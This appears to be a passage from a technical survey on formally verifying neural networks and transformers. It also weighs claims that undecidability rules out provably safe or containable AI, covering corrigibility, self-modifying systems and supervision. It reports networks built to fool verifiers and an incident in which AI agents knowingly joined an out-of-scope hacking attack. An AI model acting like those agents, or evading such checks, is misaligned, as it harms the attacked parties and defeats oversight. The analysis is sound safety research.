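Katz and colleagues acknowledged that Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic for speed and that they could not guarantee its soundness. Many later verifiers round their bounds outwards so that they contain the exact output. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) proved that these bounds may still exclude the output the network produces when it runs. They built networks that classify handwritten digits correctly in some computing environments and almost always wrongly in others.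 Each of the eight verifiers they tested, including an earlier form of α,β-CROWN, missed the problem in at least one of these networks.

The result shows that a proof about the exact network does not protect against someone who wants to hide a fault. It does not show that ordinary training produces such behaviour, because these networks were designed to deceive verifiers. Szász and colleagues note that bound propagation is sound for the running network if the device always performs the same operations in the same order and if the verifier follows that order with the same precision and rounding. A computer on an aircraft that runs one small network could meet this condition more easily than a shared data centre.

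Verifiers also have ordinary bugs. *SoundnessBench* (2024) trained networks with 206 hidden counterexamples and used them to find errors in α,β-CROWN and two other leading tools. In the 2026 competition, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one incorrect result. α,β-CROWN gave one, NeuralSAT 94 and Agate 955. These counts include invalid counterexamples, so not every incorrect result was a false proof. Agate had a bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples.

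The organisers can easily test a counterexample by running the network on it. Earlier rules allowed a small numerical tolerance, so a proof and a counterexample for the same check could both count as correct. In 2026 a counterexample could overturn another tool's proof only if it violated the specification with no tolerance when they ran it. But a false proof is detected only if someone finds a counterexample. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 checks on the small vision transformers, whereas α,β-CROWN reported 123. Nobody has refuted any of ACT's proofs, but the benchmark's designers had removed images with easily found counterexamples, so an error would be hard to notice. Ladner and colleagues name a longer-term goal of requiring every tool to supply a proof that a separate program can check, as Lean's kernel checks mathematical proofs.

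### Why "behaves sensibly on any image" is not such a property

The inputs of an ACAS Xu network are physical quantities, so an engineer can describe "close, straight ahead and approaching" with a few inequalities. The inputs of an image classifier are the brightness values of pixels. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and nobody knows a formula that picks out the lists of numbers that show a stop sign, which is why we train a network to do it. Most lists of 3,072 numbers look like random noise and have no correct label.

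Researchers therefore check a more modest property, local robustness. They choose an image p that the network labels c, and a small number ε. The property is:

for every image x in which each value differs from the corresponding value in p by at most ε, the score for c is at least as high as the score for any other label

This property consists of linear inequalities, so a verifier can check it. For one classifier in the 2026 competition, which labels 83.5% of its test images correctly, α,β-CROWN proved for 66% of the test images that the label is right and stays right when every value changes by up to 2/255 of its range. A new photograph will almost certainly lie outside every region checked, so these proofs don't cover it. Even shifting a test image sideways by a few pixels can change many values by far more than ε. And if the network mislabels p, a proof of local robustness only shows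 that it gives every image within ε of p the same wrong label.

We cannot fix this by requiring robustness around every possible image. Any two images, such as a cat and a dog, are connected by a chain of images in which each differs from the next by at most ε. If no such step could change the label, the network would give every image the same label. Katz and colleagues considered a global property that avoids this problem by limiting how much the scores can change instead of forbidding changes in the label, but they could prove it only for small networks.

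Images can also be described indirectly. For one benchmark, researchers trained a generator, a network that draws a road scene from five numbers: the distance to the vehicle ahead and four that vary the surroundings. They joined it to a second network that estimates the distance from the picture. A verifier can then check that the estimate is close to the true distance for whole ranges of these five numbers. One verifier, α,β-CROWN, settled 20 of the 21 checks. The proofs cover every picture the generator can draw from those ranges, but measurements on the road are needed to find out whether a real camera would produce similar pictures.

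## Networks run in a loop, and transformers

The proofs about ACAS Xu cover one pass through a network. In flight, the system runs repeatedly, and each advisory affects its next inputs. Language models also run in a loop, adding each word they produce to their input before generating the next. A loop can go on indefinitely, so the halting problem can apply again.

### Reachability with and without a step limit

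Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, studied a very simple loop. A network takes four numbers between 0 and 1 and returns four numbers between 0 and 1, which become its next input. It consists of ReLU units, with at most four in any layer. The question is whether any starting point in one region ever leads to a point in a second, target region. Linear inequalities define both regions, as in the ACAS Xu properties. The difficulty depends on the limit on the number of passes:

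| Limit on passes | Complexity of the problem |
|---|---|
| Written in unary (1,000 is a row of 1,000 marks) | NP-complete |
| Written in binary (1,000 is 1111101000) | NEXP-complete |
| No limit | undecidable |

Checking 1,000 passes takes the same work whether the limit is written in unary or binary. The notation matters because complexity theory measures that work relative to the length of the question. In unary, the question is at least as long as the limit, so a checker can join one copy of the network for each pass end to end and treat them as one ordinary network, for which a list of active units is a short certificate. In binary, a limit of a trillion takes only 40 digits, so the joined network and its certificate can be exponentially longer than the question.

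Mathematicians have proved that no polynomial-time method exists for the NEXP-complete version, whereas for the NP-complete version this is still open.

Narrow layers therefore don't make the worst case easy. Bournez and colleagues report that a polynomial-time method exists for a single pass through a network with one unit per layer, and that the question is open for two units per layer.

### A tape inside a number

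The proof turns any Turing machine into a looped network that simulates it. The network has only four numbers, so it has to store a whole tape in one of them. Writing the tape's bits after a binary point does not work because two different tapes can give the same number, as with the binary fractions 0.0111… and 0.1000…. Reading the first bit would also require an output that jumps at 1/2, which a ReLU network cannot produce.

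The solution, which goes back to Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag in 1991, is to write the tape in base 4 and use only the digits 1 and 3, with 1 for the bit 0 and 3 for the bit 1. A tape that begins with 0 is then a number between 1/4 and 1/2, and one that begins with 1 is between 3/4 and 1. The gap leaves room for a slope instead of a jump, so a few ReLU units can read the first digit and remove it:

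first(x) = 1 + 8 ReLU(x − 1/2) − 8 ReLU(x − 3/4)

rest(x) = 4x − first(x)

For example, the bits 1, 0, 1 become 0.313 in base 4, which is 55/64. The formulas give a first digit of 3 and a remainder of 7/16, which is 0.13 in base 4. To put a digit d in front of x, the network computes (x + d)/4. It stores the tape to the left of the head in one number, and the machine's state and the rest of the tape in a second. To move the head, it removes a digit from the front of one number and adds a digit to the front of the other. It uses a third number as working space.

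The fourth number is a flag for invalid starting points. The verification question allows every point in a region, but almost none of these points encodes a tape. For example, 1/8 is 0.02 in base 4, which doesn't encode a tape. The network still computes something from such a point, and the result might land in the target region even if the Turing machine never accepts any tape. The network cannot convert these points into valid tapes beforehand. Its output changes continuously with its input, and there are gaps between the valid tapes, so any such conversion would map every point in the region to the same tape.

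The network checks the leading digits before each step it imitates, and raises the flag if any digit is not 1 or 3. For 1/8, the flag rises from 0 to 1/2. The flag can never fall, and the target region requires it to be 0, so no run that reads an invalid digit can count as a success. The network checks only the digits that the machine reads, one position at a time, because no finite network could check an endless tape in one pass.

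If the Turing machine is universal, the result is one fixed network that can run every program, because the program is part of the network's starting state. The question about its inputs is undecidable even though the network is fixed, as it was for the calculator with registers of unlimited size.

All this requires exact arithmetic. Each shift of the tape multiplies a number by 4, so it also multiplies any rounding error by 4. A 64-bit floating-point number has 53 significant bits, enough for 26 base-4 digits. On a real computer the four numbers have finitely many possible values, so reachability is decidable in principle, as it was for the toy calculator. Verification might also be easier without the repeated stretching. Bournez and colleagues believe that the worst case with a step limit is less severe for networks that never move two points farther apart, but they have not proved it.

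### How far a transformer can count

Large language models are transformers, networks that read a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of layers. Some layers process each position in the sequence separately. In attention layers, each position scores other positions, usually only earlier ones, using the contents of both, and takes in information from those with high scores. Most real transformers use softmax attention, a weighted average in which each position's weight is proportional to e raised to its score. Theorists also study hard attention, which copies from the single position with the highest score. After the last layer, the numbers at the last position determine the next token or, in much of the theory, whether the transformer accepts the text.

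Texts can have any length, so a claim about all inputs covers infinitely many cases even if the transformer runs only once. *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proves that deciding whether a transformer with hard attention accepts at least one text is EXPSPACE-complete. A verifier has to decide the same thing if "accepts" means "violates the specification". An algorithm can always do this, but in the worst case the memory it needs grows exponentially with the size of the transformer.

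The proof depends on the ability of attention to check a counter. Here is a text made of numbered blocks, each with a symbol a₁, a₂ and so on from a small set:

```
0000 a₁ # 0001 a₂ # 0010 a₃ # ... # 1111 a₁₆ #
```

At each # sign, the transformer attends to the nearest earlier # sign and checks that the block number has gone up by 1. It also checks that the first number is 0000 and the last is 1111, so only a text with 16 blocks can pass. If the block numbers have n bits instead of four, the text must have 2ⁿ blocks, but the size of the transformer grows only polynomially with n.

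Many such texts, placed one after another, can be read as the rows of a table with 2ⁿ columns. To compare a block with the one above it, the transformer has to find the most recent earlier block with the same number. It can do this by writing the bits as −1 and 1, multiplying the two block numbers bit by bit and adding the products. The total is n if the numbers are equal and at most n − 2 if they differ, so earlier blocks in the same column get the highest score, and the transformer selects the most recent of them. Each row can then hold the 2ⁿ tape cells of a Turing machine, and the transformer can check that every row follows from the one above by the machine's rules. It accepts a text exactly when the text is a complete record of an accepting run.

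The machine can itself be a counter that uses all 2ⁿ cells as bits. It then takes at least 2^(2ⁿ) steps to finish, and the shortest text that the transformer accepts is at least that long. For n = 10 this is more than 10³⁰⁸ symbols, and tests on shorter texts would find only rejections. The problem is probably easier for some other designs. Bergsträßer and colleagues show that it belongs to NEXP if every layer looks only backwards and ties go to the earliest position instead of the most recent.

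The theorem still holds if the transformer stores every number with a fixed number of bits, as real ones do. It does not cover softmax attention, and Bergsträßer and colleagues leave open how compactly fixed-precision softmax transformers can describe such texts. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves a milder limit for one class of transformers that round every number to a fixed number of bits. If two transformers in this class accept different sets of texts, they disagree on some text whose length is at most exponential in their size, so the shortest such text cannot be doubly exponential in length.

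### Writing out intermediate steps

A language model that writes out its reasoning rereads its own text before choosing each new token, so the text serves as memory. Jiang, Hahn and colleagues proved in *Softmax Transformers Are Turing-Complete* (2025) that softmax transformers can carry out any computation this way if they can write without limit. Earlier proofs used hard attention to find the tape cell under a Turing machine's head. Softmax attention averages over many positions, which makes it poorly suited to finding a single cell but well suited to counting. In the new proof, the transformer therefore imitates a counter machine, like the calculator with two unlimited registers.

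A transformer can imitate a counter machine by writing one token for each step, such as "add 1 to A" or "subtract 1 from A". If A starts at 0, its current value is the number of additions minus the number of subtractions so far. An attention layer that weights all positions equally can compute the share of tokens of each kind, and A is 0 exactly when the shares of additions and subtractions are equal. The last token and the results of these tests for 0 determine the next step. Since this works for every counter machine, no algorithm can decide, for all these transformers and inputs, whether the transformer ever finishes.

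By contrast, *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a single transformer with finite precision cannot correctly evaluate arithmetic expressions of every length, even with intermediate steps. In a long enough text, small attention weights round to zero and the numbers that encode positions begin to repeat, so the transformer gives the same output for some inputs that need different answers.

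Unlimited precision does not fully solve the problem. Qiao and colleagues show that changing one earlier token in a text of n tokens changes the final output by at most a constant times (ln n)^(L−1)/n, where L is the number of layers. This bound shrinks towards zero as the text grows, so the transformer cannot keep a fixed margin of confidence in its answers. Jiang and colleagues avoid this limit by multiplying the attention scores by log n, which lets attention stay focused on a few positions however long the text is. Qiao and colleagues describe earlier results, including that of Jiang and colleagues, as providing a different transformer for each input length, but Jiang and colleagues state their result for inputs of every length. The theorems do not contradict each other because they make different assumptions about attention and precision.

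Qiao and colleagues also prove that an agent can be Turing-complete even if its transformers have finite precision. Their agent runs the transformers in a loop with simple tools and unlimited memory outside the network.

### What a deployed model satisfies

Each of these theorems leaves something unlimited that is limited in a real system:

| Result | What it leaves unlimited |
|---|---|
| Looped ReLU networks: reachability undecidable (Bournez and colleagues) | number of passes, digits in each number |
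| Hard-attention transformers: EXPSPACE-complete (Bergsträßer and colleagues) | length of the text |
| Softmax transformers with intermediate steps: Turing-complete (Jiang and colleagues) | length of the text, and precision that grows with it |
| Fixed-precision transformers: not Turing-complete (Qiao and colleagues) | length of the text |
| Agents: Turing-complete (Qiao and colleagues) | external memory |

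A deployed language model has fixed weights, numbers of fixed size and a limited context, the amount of text it can read at once. An agent also has a disk and other memory, but these are finite too. Questions about such systems are therefore decidable in principle, as they are for the calculator with a kilobyte of memory. Exhaustive search is just as hopeless, though. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context of a million tokens give about 10^5,000,000 possible full contexts. A practical proof needs some structure that lets it cover many texts at once.

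### Verifying programs modelled on transformers

C-RASP is a small programming language that theorists use as a model of softmax transformers. A C-RASP program can count how many positions up to the current one satisfy a condition, add or subtract such counts, and compare them. This program checks whether square brackets are balanced:

```
opens    = number of [ so far
closes   = number of ] so far
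broken   = (closes > opens)
balanced = (broken has never been true) and (opens = closes)
```

It accepts a text if "balanced" is true at the last position. Here is a run on a text of four brackets:

| Text so far | opens | closes | broken | balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `[` | 1 | 0 | no | no |
| `[]` | 1 | 1 | no | yes |
| `[]]` | 1 | 2 | yes | no |
| `[]][` | 2 | 2 | no | no |

The two counts are equal again at the end, but the program rejects the text because the third bracket had no open bracket to close.

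The language has no loops or jumps, yet Yang and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide, for every C-RASP program, whether it accepts any text. They used an undecidable problem, whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. One can break any such equation into steps of the form x = c, x + y = z and x × y = z. A text represents a possible solution, in which each variable's value is the number of times its letter occurs. A C-RASP program can check sums by comparing counts, and products with the help of extra letters. The program accepts a text exactly when the counts solve the equation, so it accepts some text exactly when a solution exists.

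This also limits what we can prove by testing. For each program size, there is a length such that any two C-RASP programs of that size agree on all texts if they agree on all texts up to that length. But this length grows with program size faster than any computable function, as the busy beaver numbers do, so we can't compute from the program size when it is safe to stop testing.

Many particular programs are still easy to verify. For example, we can prove that the bracket program accepts only texts of even length. The sum of "opens" and "closes" always equals the number of brackets read, because both start at 0 and every bracket adds 1 to one of them. This invariant holds for texts of every length. When the program accepts, the two counts are equal, so the length is twice "opens".

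Jiang, Hague and colleagues automated such checks in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* (2026). Their tool translates C-RASP into Lustre, a language for control software in which each variable is a stream of values. For instance, "opens" becomes its previous value, plus 1 if the new symbol is an opening bracket. A model checker called Kind2 then tries to prove that a property holds for every possible input or find an input that violates it. Given the claim that any text with exactly three closing brackets is balanced, it could return `]]]` as a counterexample.

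The tool can also search for a smaller program that accepts the same texts as a given one. It makes random changes to a candidate program and tends to keep those that improve the fit to a set of examples. When a candidate fits them all, Kind2 checks whether it is equivalent to the original. If it isn't, Kind2 finds a text on which the two programs differ, the tool adds that text to the examples, and the search continues. For balanced brackets this took 21 rounds, with about 28 seconds of searching and 42 seconds of verification. An earlier search that used examples alone, without the equivalence check, produced a program that was right on only 99.5% of the test texts.

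Jiang and colleagues write that every benchmark took at most 300 seconds, but their detailed results show that the tool found an equivalent program within that limit for 15 of 18 languages. In a harder task, where the program had to fit examples and satisfy a partial specification, it succeeded for 11. The tool writes these programs directly, without training a transformer, so its proofs apply to the programs and not to any trained network.

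### Proofs about particular trained transformers

One way to get closer to trained networks is to restrict a transformer's design so that software can convert it into readable Python code after training. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) applies a verifier to such programs. In one task, the programs had to report how often each symbol occurs in a text, and retraining with more examples of large counts produced programs that were correct on every input in the checked domain. The domains were small because verification takes a lot of computation.

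Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied very small transformers with ordinary weights in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 of them, each with a single attention layer, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so one can run a network on all of them. This takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations and gives an average accuracy of 99.92%.

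The aim was to use an understanding of how the networks work to prove nearly as much with far less computation. The networks attend to a number about 3.4 times as much as to the number just below it, and they copy whatever they attend to, so they usually output the largest number. Since attention averages its inputs, a mixture of smaller numbers cannot distort the output more than several copies of the most distorting one. Checking inputs with at most three different numbers, plus a worst-case allowance for their order, is therefore enough. This reduces the work to about 2²⁵ operations, and the proof guarantees an average accuracy of at least 95.31%. A shorter proof with about 2²¹ operations guarantees only 70.2%.

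The guarantees weaken because some weights follow no pattern that people can describe. The proof must assume that these irregularities combine in the worst possible way, although in practice they mostly cancel out. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applied the approach to small networks trained on group operations, such as combining two rotations, and obtained informative guarantees for most of them.

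People had to write a new proof method for each kind of model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a general method based on a crosscoder, an additional network trained to describe a model's internal numbers as combinations of recurring features. The proof bounds the error of this description layer by layer. Each layer can multiply the previous layer's error by some constant and then adds an error of its own. If the constant were 3, ten layers could multiply the first error by 59,049. For a 33-million-parameter model that writes short English stories, the errors were too large to guarantee anything about the whole model, but the bounds for a single layer were still informative.

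Other proofs cover only the neighbourhood of one input, as local robustness proofs for image classifiers do. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a method to prove, for example, that the positions with the most attention stay the same under every small change within set limits. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) says the models in such work are small because proofs and verification are difficult to scale to modern transformers.

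Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, reached a much larger size by changing the model. Somani first verified the parts of a transformer with about 8,000 parameters that choose a closing quotation mark or bracket to match the opening one, checking all 128 possible inputs for each task. The next model was the size of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with about 124 million parameters. Somani removed operations that are hard to verify, replaced some attention with short readable programs and adjusted the weights that connect these programs to the rest of the model. A solver confirmed in 67 seconds that the resulting circuit, which has three connections, chooses correctly between single and double quotation marks on 1,280 fixed prompts.

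There are few enough prompts to run the circuit on each one, but the proof also covers infinitely many small changes to the circuit's last internal numbers. Each quotation mark's score is a weighted sum of these numbers. If each number changes by at most ε, the gap between the two scores changes by at most ε times the sum of the absolute differences between their weights. The choice stays the same as long as the original gap is larger than this bound, which it was on every prompt for ε = 0.01.

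The proof covers the rebuilt circuit but not the original model, and it doesn't extend to other prompts. The same approach failed to isolate a small circuit for a nearly identical task, matching square and curly brackets. The model's attention layers are made up of 144 separate units called attention heads. Circuits that kept only some of these heads were almost always right, but the only circuit that made no errors kept all 144.

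## Does Rice's theorem rule out provably safe AI?

Proofs about trained transformers have so far covered small circuits and short lists of inputs. Better tools might extend these proofs, but several authors argue that the halting problem and Rice's theorem make it impossible for any tool to prove an advanced AI system safe. Most of these arguments start from correct theorems about very large classes of programs, but it is less clear that their conclusions about a single AI system follow.

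### A program that halts and then does harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) give the best-known version in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. They model a superintelligence, a hypothetical machine far more intelligent than any human, as a program R that receives a description D of the state of the world and acts on the world according to its output. Containing it would require a control program that blocks R whenever running it on D would harm humans and lets it run otherwise.

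The control program therefore has to decide whether running R on D is harmful. To show that no algorithm can do this for every R and D, Alfonseca and colleagues use a short program:

```
HaltHarm(T, I):
    run Turing machine T on input I
    harm humans
```

Running T harms nobody, because a Turing machine only writes on its tape. HaltHarm therefore does harm exactly when T halts on I, so a perfect harm checker would solve the halting problem. The proof of Rice's theorem uses the same construction, with some other behaviour in place of harm.

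To apply this to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the machine can simulate any Turing machine and that its language includes at least one operation that harms humans. They accept that formal verification works for restricted classes of programs, such as train-scheduling software, but they think a machine restricted in this way could not help with problems like epidemics, poverty and climate change. They write that a harm checker could at best have an error rate that is arbitrarily small but never zero.

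The theorem is correct, but this definition of containment requires more than safety, because the control program must also allow every harmless run. A control program that allows only the runs it can prove harmless never allows a harmful one, and its only errors are blocking harmless runs. The theorem rules out a control program that is sound, complete and guaranteed to stop. It doesn't show how useful a sound but incomplete one could be.

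### The reply from Cambridge

Some press reports presented the paper as a proof that nobody can make complex AI safe. Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk disagreed. Their *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) makes two main points. One is that engineers study particular programs, not arbitrary ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy to predict. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof.

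CSER's other point is that developers can build an AI system that does not run arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out any program, but people choose their calculations for reasons, and CSER expects an intelligent machine to do the same. CSER also warns that complex AI systems may have unintended consequences that are hard to predict in practice.

The first point is not enough by itself, so the reply depends on the second. HaltHarm is a particular program with a fixed text, and only its inputs T and I vary, yet no algorithm can decide which inputs lead to harm. The calculator with unlimited registers had the same problem, because it was one device that could run any program.

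That point no longer describes common practice. In 2026 AI agents routinely write and run programs, as Claude Code did when it wrote the network verifier Vibecheck. Nobody lists in advance which programs such an agent may run.

Even so, people can prove some safety properties of a system that runs an agent's programs. HaltHarm does harm only because its second line can reach a harmful operation. If a program runs on a kernel like seL4 and has no capability for a certain file, it cannot change that file, whatever it computes and whether or not it halts. Alfonseca and colleagues write that nobody can prove that opening a phone app will not start a chain of events that ends in a nuclear war. They are right that no proof can cover every possible chain of events, but people can prove that the app cannot open a network connection.

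Isolation helps less when the agent needs dangerous access to do its work. A kernel can deny network access, but it cannot generally distinguish a legitimate request from an attack. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents recognised that the attack was outside the intended scope, and one even wrote this down, but they took part anyway. One gave its reasons as "task impossible, peers doing it". The halting problem does not explain this failure, since the agents' access allowed the attack and they knew it was out of scope.

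### Building AI from parts that always stop

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, agree that no algorithm can check every AI system and propose building systems that are easier to check. Developers would start with components that they have proved to have a desired property and combine them using only operations that they have proved to preserve it. Every system built this way has the property, and there are infinitely many such systems.

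Melo and colleagues discuss halting more than any other property. One pass through an ordinary neural network always halts, but a language model that writes until it produces an end-of-text token might never stop, so developers limit the number of tokens. Even with that limit, an agent that calls the model repeatedly might never stop. They therefore want the whole agent to have a limit, such as a step counter that eventually forces it into a final state that no input can make it leave.

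Halting is easy to preserve, because if two parts halt, running one after the other also halts. Harmlessness is harder to preserve. Großmann cites research in which individually safe answers together revealed harmful information. Developers therefore have to prove both that each part is harmless and that the way they combine the parts is harmless.

For a model M that always halts, Melo and colleagues also propose an output filter:

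```
o = M(i)
if the judge approves output o for input i, return o
otherwise, return a default output that the judge approves
```

The filter needs a judge, a program that always stops and correctly determines whether an output is acceptable for a given input. Every input must also have at least one acceptable output. The proof is then immediate, because the judge accepts the result on both branches, regardless of how M works or how badly it was trained.

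One example from Melo and colleagues is a network that estimates the probability that a picture shows a cat. If the network returns 1.3, the filter changes it to 1. This guarantees a number between 0 and 1, but not a correct answer. Filtering medical advice in the same way would require a program that recognises good medical advice. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining such a judge is the main difficulty. Their judge also checks one output at a time, so an agent might do harm through a series of outputs that are each acceptable.

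Melo and colleagues write that if a system always halts, its other properties become decidable too. Their claim also requires a limit on the inputs, because the Goldbach program in the background section halts on every input. If the input has L bits, a checker can run the system on all 2ᴸ inputs and submit each output to the judge.

Such a check is possible in principle but rarely practical. Melo and colleagues suggest that the number of possible states should be about 2⁸⁰ rather than 2 to the power of a million. Even 2⁸⁰ checks would take 38 million years at a billion checks a second. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 24,576 bits, so there are 2 to the power of 24,576 possible images of that size.

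### Must a verifier be unsound, incomplete or slow?

In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) argues that no verifier of AI alignment can be sound, complete and tractable all at once, where tractable means running in time polynomial in the size of the system. A system counts as aligned if it scores high enough on a formally defined objective that covers all inputs. Agarwal gives two arguments and describes them as independent.

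One argument combines Rice's theorem with the NP-completeness of verifying ReLU networks. Agarwal notes that deployed language models have limited context and precision, so the relevant result for them is NP-hardness, not undecidability. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time verifier is sound and complete for every ReLU network. We can infer little from this about a particular network, as the ACAS Xu results illustrate.

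The other argument is statistical. In polynomial time a verifier can try only a limited number of inputs. Two systems may agree on all of them and differ elsewhere, so that one is aligned and the other is not. The verifier has to give both the same verdict, which will be wrong for one of them. Agarwal's example is a system with a single parameter θ and inputs between 0 and 1:

f(x) = 1 if x > θ, and 0 otherwise

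The system is aligned if it outputs 1 for at least 95% of the inputs, which means θ is at most 0.05. A system with θ = 0.04 is aligned and one with θ = 0.06 is not, but their outputs differ only when x is between 0.04 and 0.06. A verifier that tries no input in that range cannot tell them apart.

However, a verifier can read θ and compare it with 0.05. This check takes one step and is sound and complete. Agarwal's definitions allow it because they give the verifier the system itself. But a later step in the proof assumes that the verifier only tries inputs and observes outputs.

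Even a verifier that cannot read θ does well in this example if it knows the specification. It can test the system at x = 0.05. If the output is 1, θ is below 0.05 and the system is aligned. If the output is 0, the system is misaligned unless θ is exactly 0.05. Agarwal also proves a general lower bound on how many aligned systems such a verifier must reject, but in that proof, the boundary between aligned and misaligned systems is set after the verifier has chosen its inputs.

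Agarwal's own experiment uses the network's weights. The network has two inputs and 32 hidden units, and the property to be proved is that the output is at least 0.5 whenever both inputs are between 0.5 and 1. Interval bounds proved this for regions covering up to 49% of this square of inputs, but not for larger regions. Each proof covers infinitely many inputs, which no finite set of tests could do.

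The failure on larger regions is only a weakness of interval bounds, though Agarwal presents it as an example of the statistical limit. The 32 hidden units divide the input plane along at most 32 straight lines, into at most 529 pieces. The network is linear on each piece, so its lowest output there is at a corner. A program could check all the corners almost instantly. Agarwal also reports 95% accuracy on a grid of points, so the network may not have the property on the whole square. If it doesn't, the verifier should not certify it.

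The two arguments are not independent either. If P equals NP, a polynomial-time verifier that reads the weights could decide properties like those of ACAS Xu for every ReLU network. The statistical argument does apply to an auditor who can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. Without further assumptions, no number of successful tests proves anything about the untested inputs. This is a good reason to give auditors access to the weights.

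Agarwal's practical advice doesn't depend on the second argument. Anyone who claims a system is safe should state whether the method gives up soundness, completeness or speed, which inputs and specification the guarantee covers, and what it leaves out.

### Are some cases too complex to certify?

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, argues that any fixed verifier must miss some cases of good behaviour because they are too complex. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a text x is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million 0s have low complexity, because a short loop prints them. A million random bits almost certainly have a complexity of nearly a million, because there are far fewer short programs than long texts. In Hasan's paper, x records an AI system's input, its output and the policy the output should follow.

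Hasan's theorem is that for any sound proof system whose proofs a computer can list, there is a limit on n beyond which the system cannot prove any statement of this form:

x complies with the policy, and K(x) > n

Suppose a system could prove such a statement with n equal to a trillion. We could then write a program that goes through all the proofs in order, stops at the first proof of such a statement and prints its x. This program contains only a description of the proof system and the number one trillion, so it is far shorter than a trillion bits. But it prints x, so K(x) is less than a trillion and the proved statement is false, which contradicts the soundness of the system.

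The argument is correct, but it does not depend on the policy. Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that a proof system cannot prove even the statement "K(x) > n" alone when n is large enough. From the theorem, Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant case above a given complexity. This does not follow, because a verifier does not have to prove that x is complex to prove that it complies.

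Suppose a policy requires a car to brake whenever a distance sensor reads less than 10 metres. The record of one moment may include a million bits of random camera noise, so its complexity is very high. The verifier can still certify every compliant record just by comparing the sensor reading with 10 and, if it is lower, checking that the output is "brake". For some other policies, such as one that requires the output to describe a Turing machine that never halts, every sound verifier misses some compliant cases. The difficulty there comes from the policy's requirement, not from the complexity of the record.

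Hasan recommends attaching a proof of compliance to each output, as in proof-carrying code. This would not avoid the limit Hasan describes, because an output could not carry a proof of compliance if the proof system contained none.

### Systems that modify themselves

Gumbau Mezquita accepts that one can in principle check any single finite system, but argues that this is not enough for an AI that modifies itself, because it may turn into a system nobody has checked. He therefore asks for a guarantee that covers all finite systems, which Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out.

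Few people need a guarantee that broad. A company that sold a single verifier for every AI system anyone might build would need it, and so would a regulator that promised a correct yes or no on every design. But the regulator could avoid this need by rejecting any design submitted without a proof. A developer needs a guarantee only for the versions that a particular system may become. The rules for changing that system may make those versions much easier to check than an arbitrary collection of systems.

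Gumbau Mezquita also proves a theorem about whether modifying a program preserves its safety status, so that a safe program stays safe and an unsafe one stays unsafe. The modification is made by an update rule, which takes the text of a program and returns the text of the next version. In his example, a program is safe if it returns an output for every input. The update rule keeps the program's behaviour on input 0 and makes it run forever on every other input.

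The updated program is never safe, so the update preserves the program's safety status exactly when the original was already unsafe. To decide this for every program, we would have to decide which programs stop on every input, and no algorithm can do that. The general proof applies Rice's theorem to the property "the update preserves this program's safety status".

Gumbau Mezquita concludes that an algorithm can certify a system as permanently safe only once its behaviour has stopped changing. But the theorem concerns a single method for all programs, and update rules that make at least one safe program unsafe. A designer can choose a different rule:

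```
receive a proposed version N and a proof
if the checker accepts the proof that N meets the specification, switch to N
otherwise, keep the current version
```

If the first version meets the specification and the checker is sound, every later version meets it too, by induction. The system's behaviour can still change indefinitely. Gumbau Mezquita notes that his theorem may not apply if the designer restricts the permitted updates, but that this sacrifices some capacity for self-improvement. The checker will indeed reject good updates if nobody has found a proof for them.

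This design has three further requirements. A kernel or the hardware must prevent every version from altering the checker, the specification or the mechanism that switches versions. The system must also wait for each check to finish before it runs the new version, because otherwise, as Gumbau Mezquita points out, there is a period without any guarantee. And people have to decide whether to trust the checker's axioms. The checker can approve a faster replacement that accepts only proofs it would accept itself, but it cannot approve one with stronger axioms by proving those axioms consistent, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it cannot prove even its own axioms consistent.

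Gumbau Mezquita also argues that one AI system cannot solve the problem by supervising another. He writes that a supervisor that can fully check a general AI must be just as general, so it needs its own supervisor, and so on without end. Any weaker supervisor, he argues, would check only a limited sample of behaviour and could miss a violation outside it. Agarwal's statistical argument relies on the same assumption, and proof checkers show why the assumption fails. Lean's small kernel can check proofs written by far more capable AI models. A weak checker can be enough if the stronger system supplies a proof and the specification is precise.

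### Checking a limited number of steps

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) studies corrigibility, a narrower goal than alignment with all human values. An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. If hackers modify an agent, the result could be any program, and no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will ever stop being corrigible. The proof uses the same idea as HaltHarm.

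The question is decidable if it covers only the first H steps. Nayebi calls this case a "decidable island" and states that, for moderate H, a randomised algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether the probability of a violation is zero. The check is easy if neither the agent nor its environment makes random choices, because the checker can run them for H steps.

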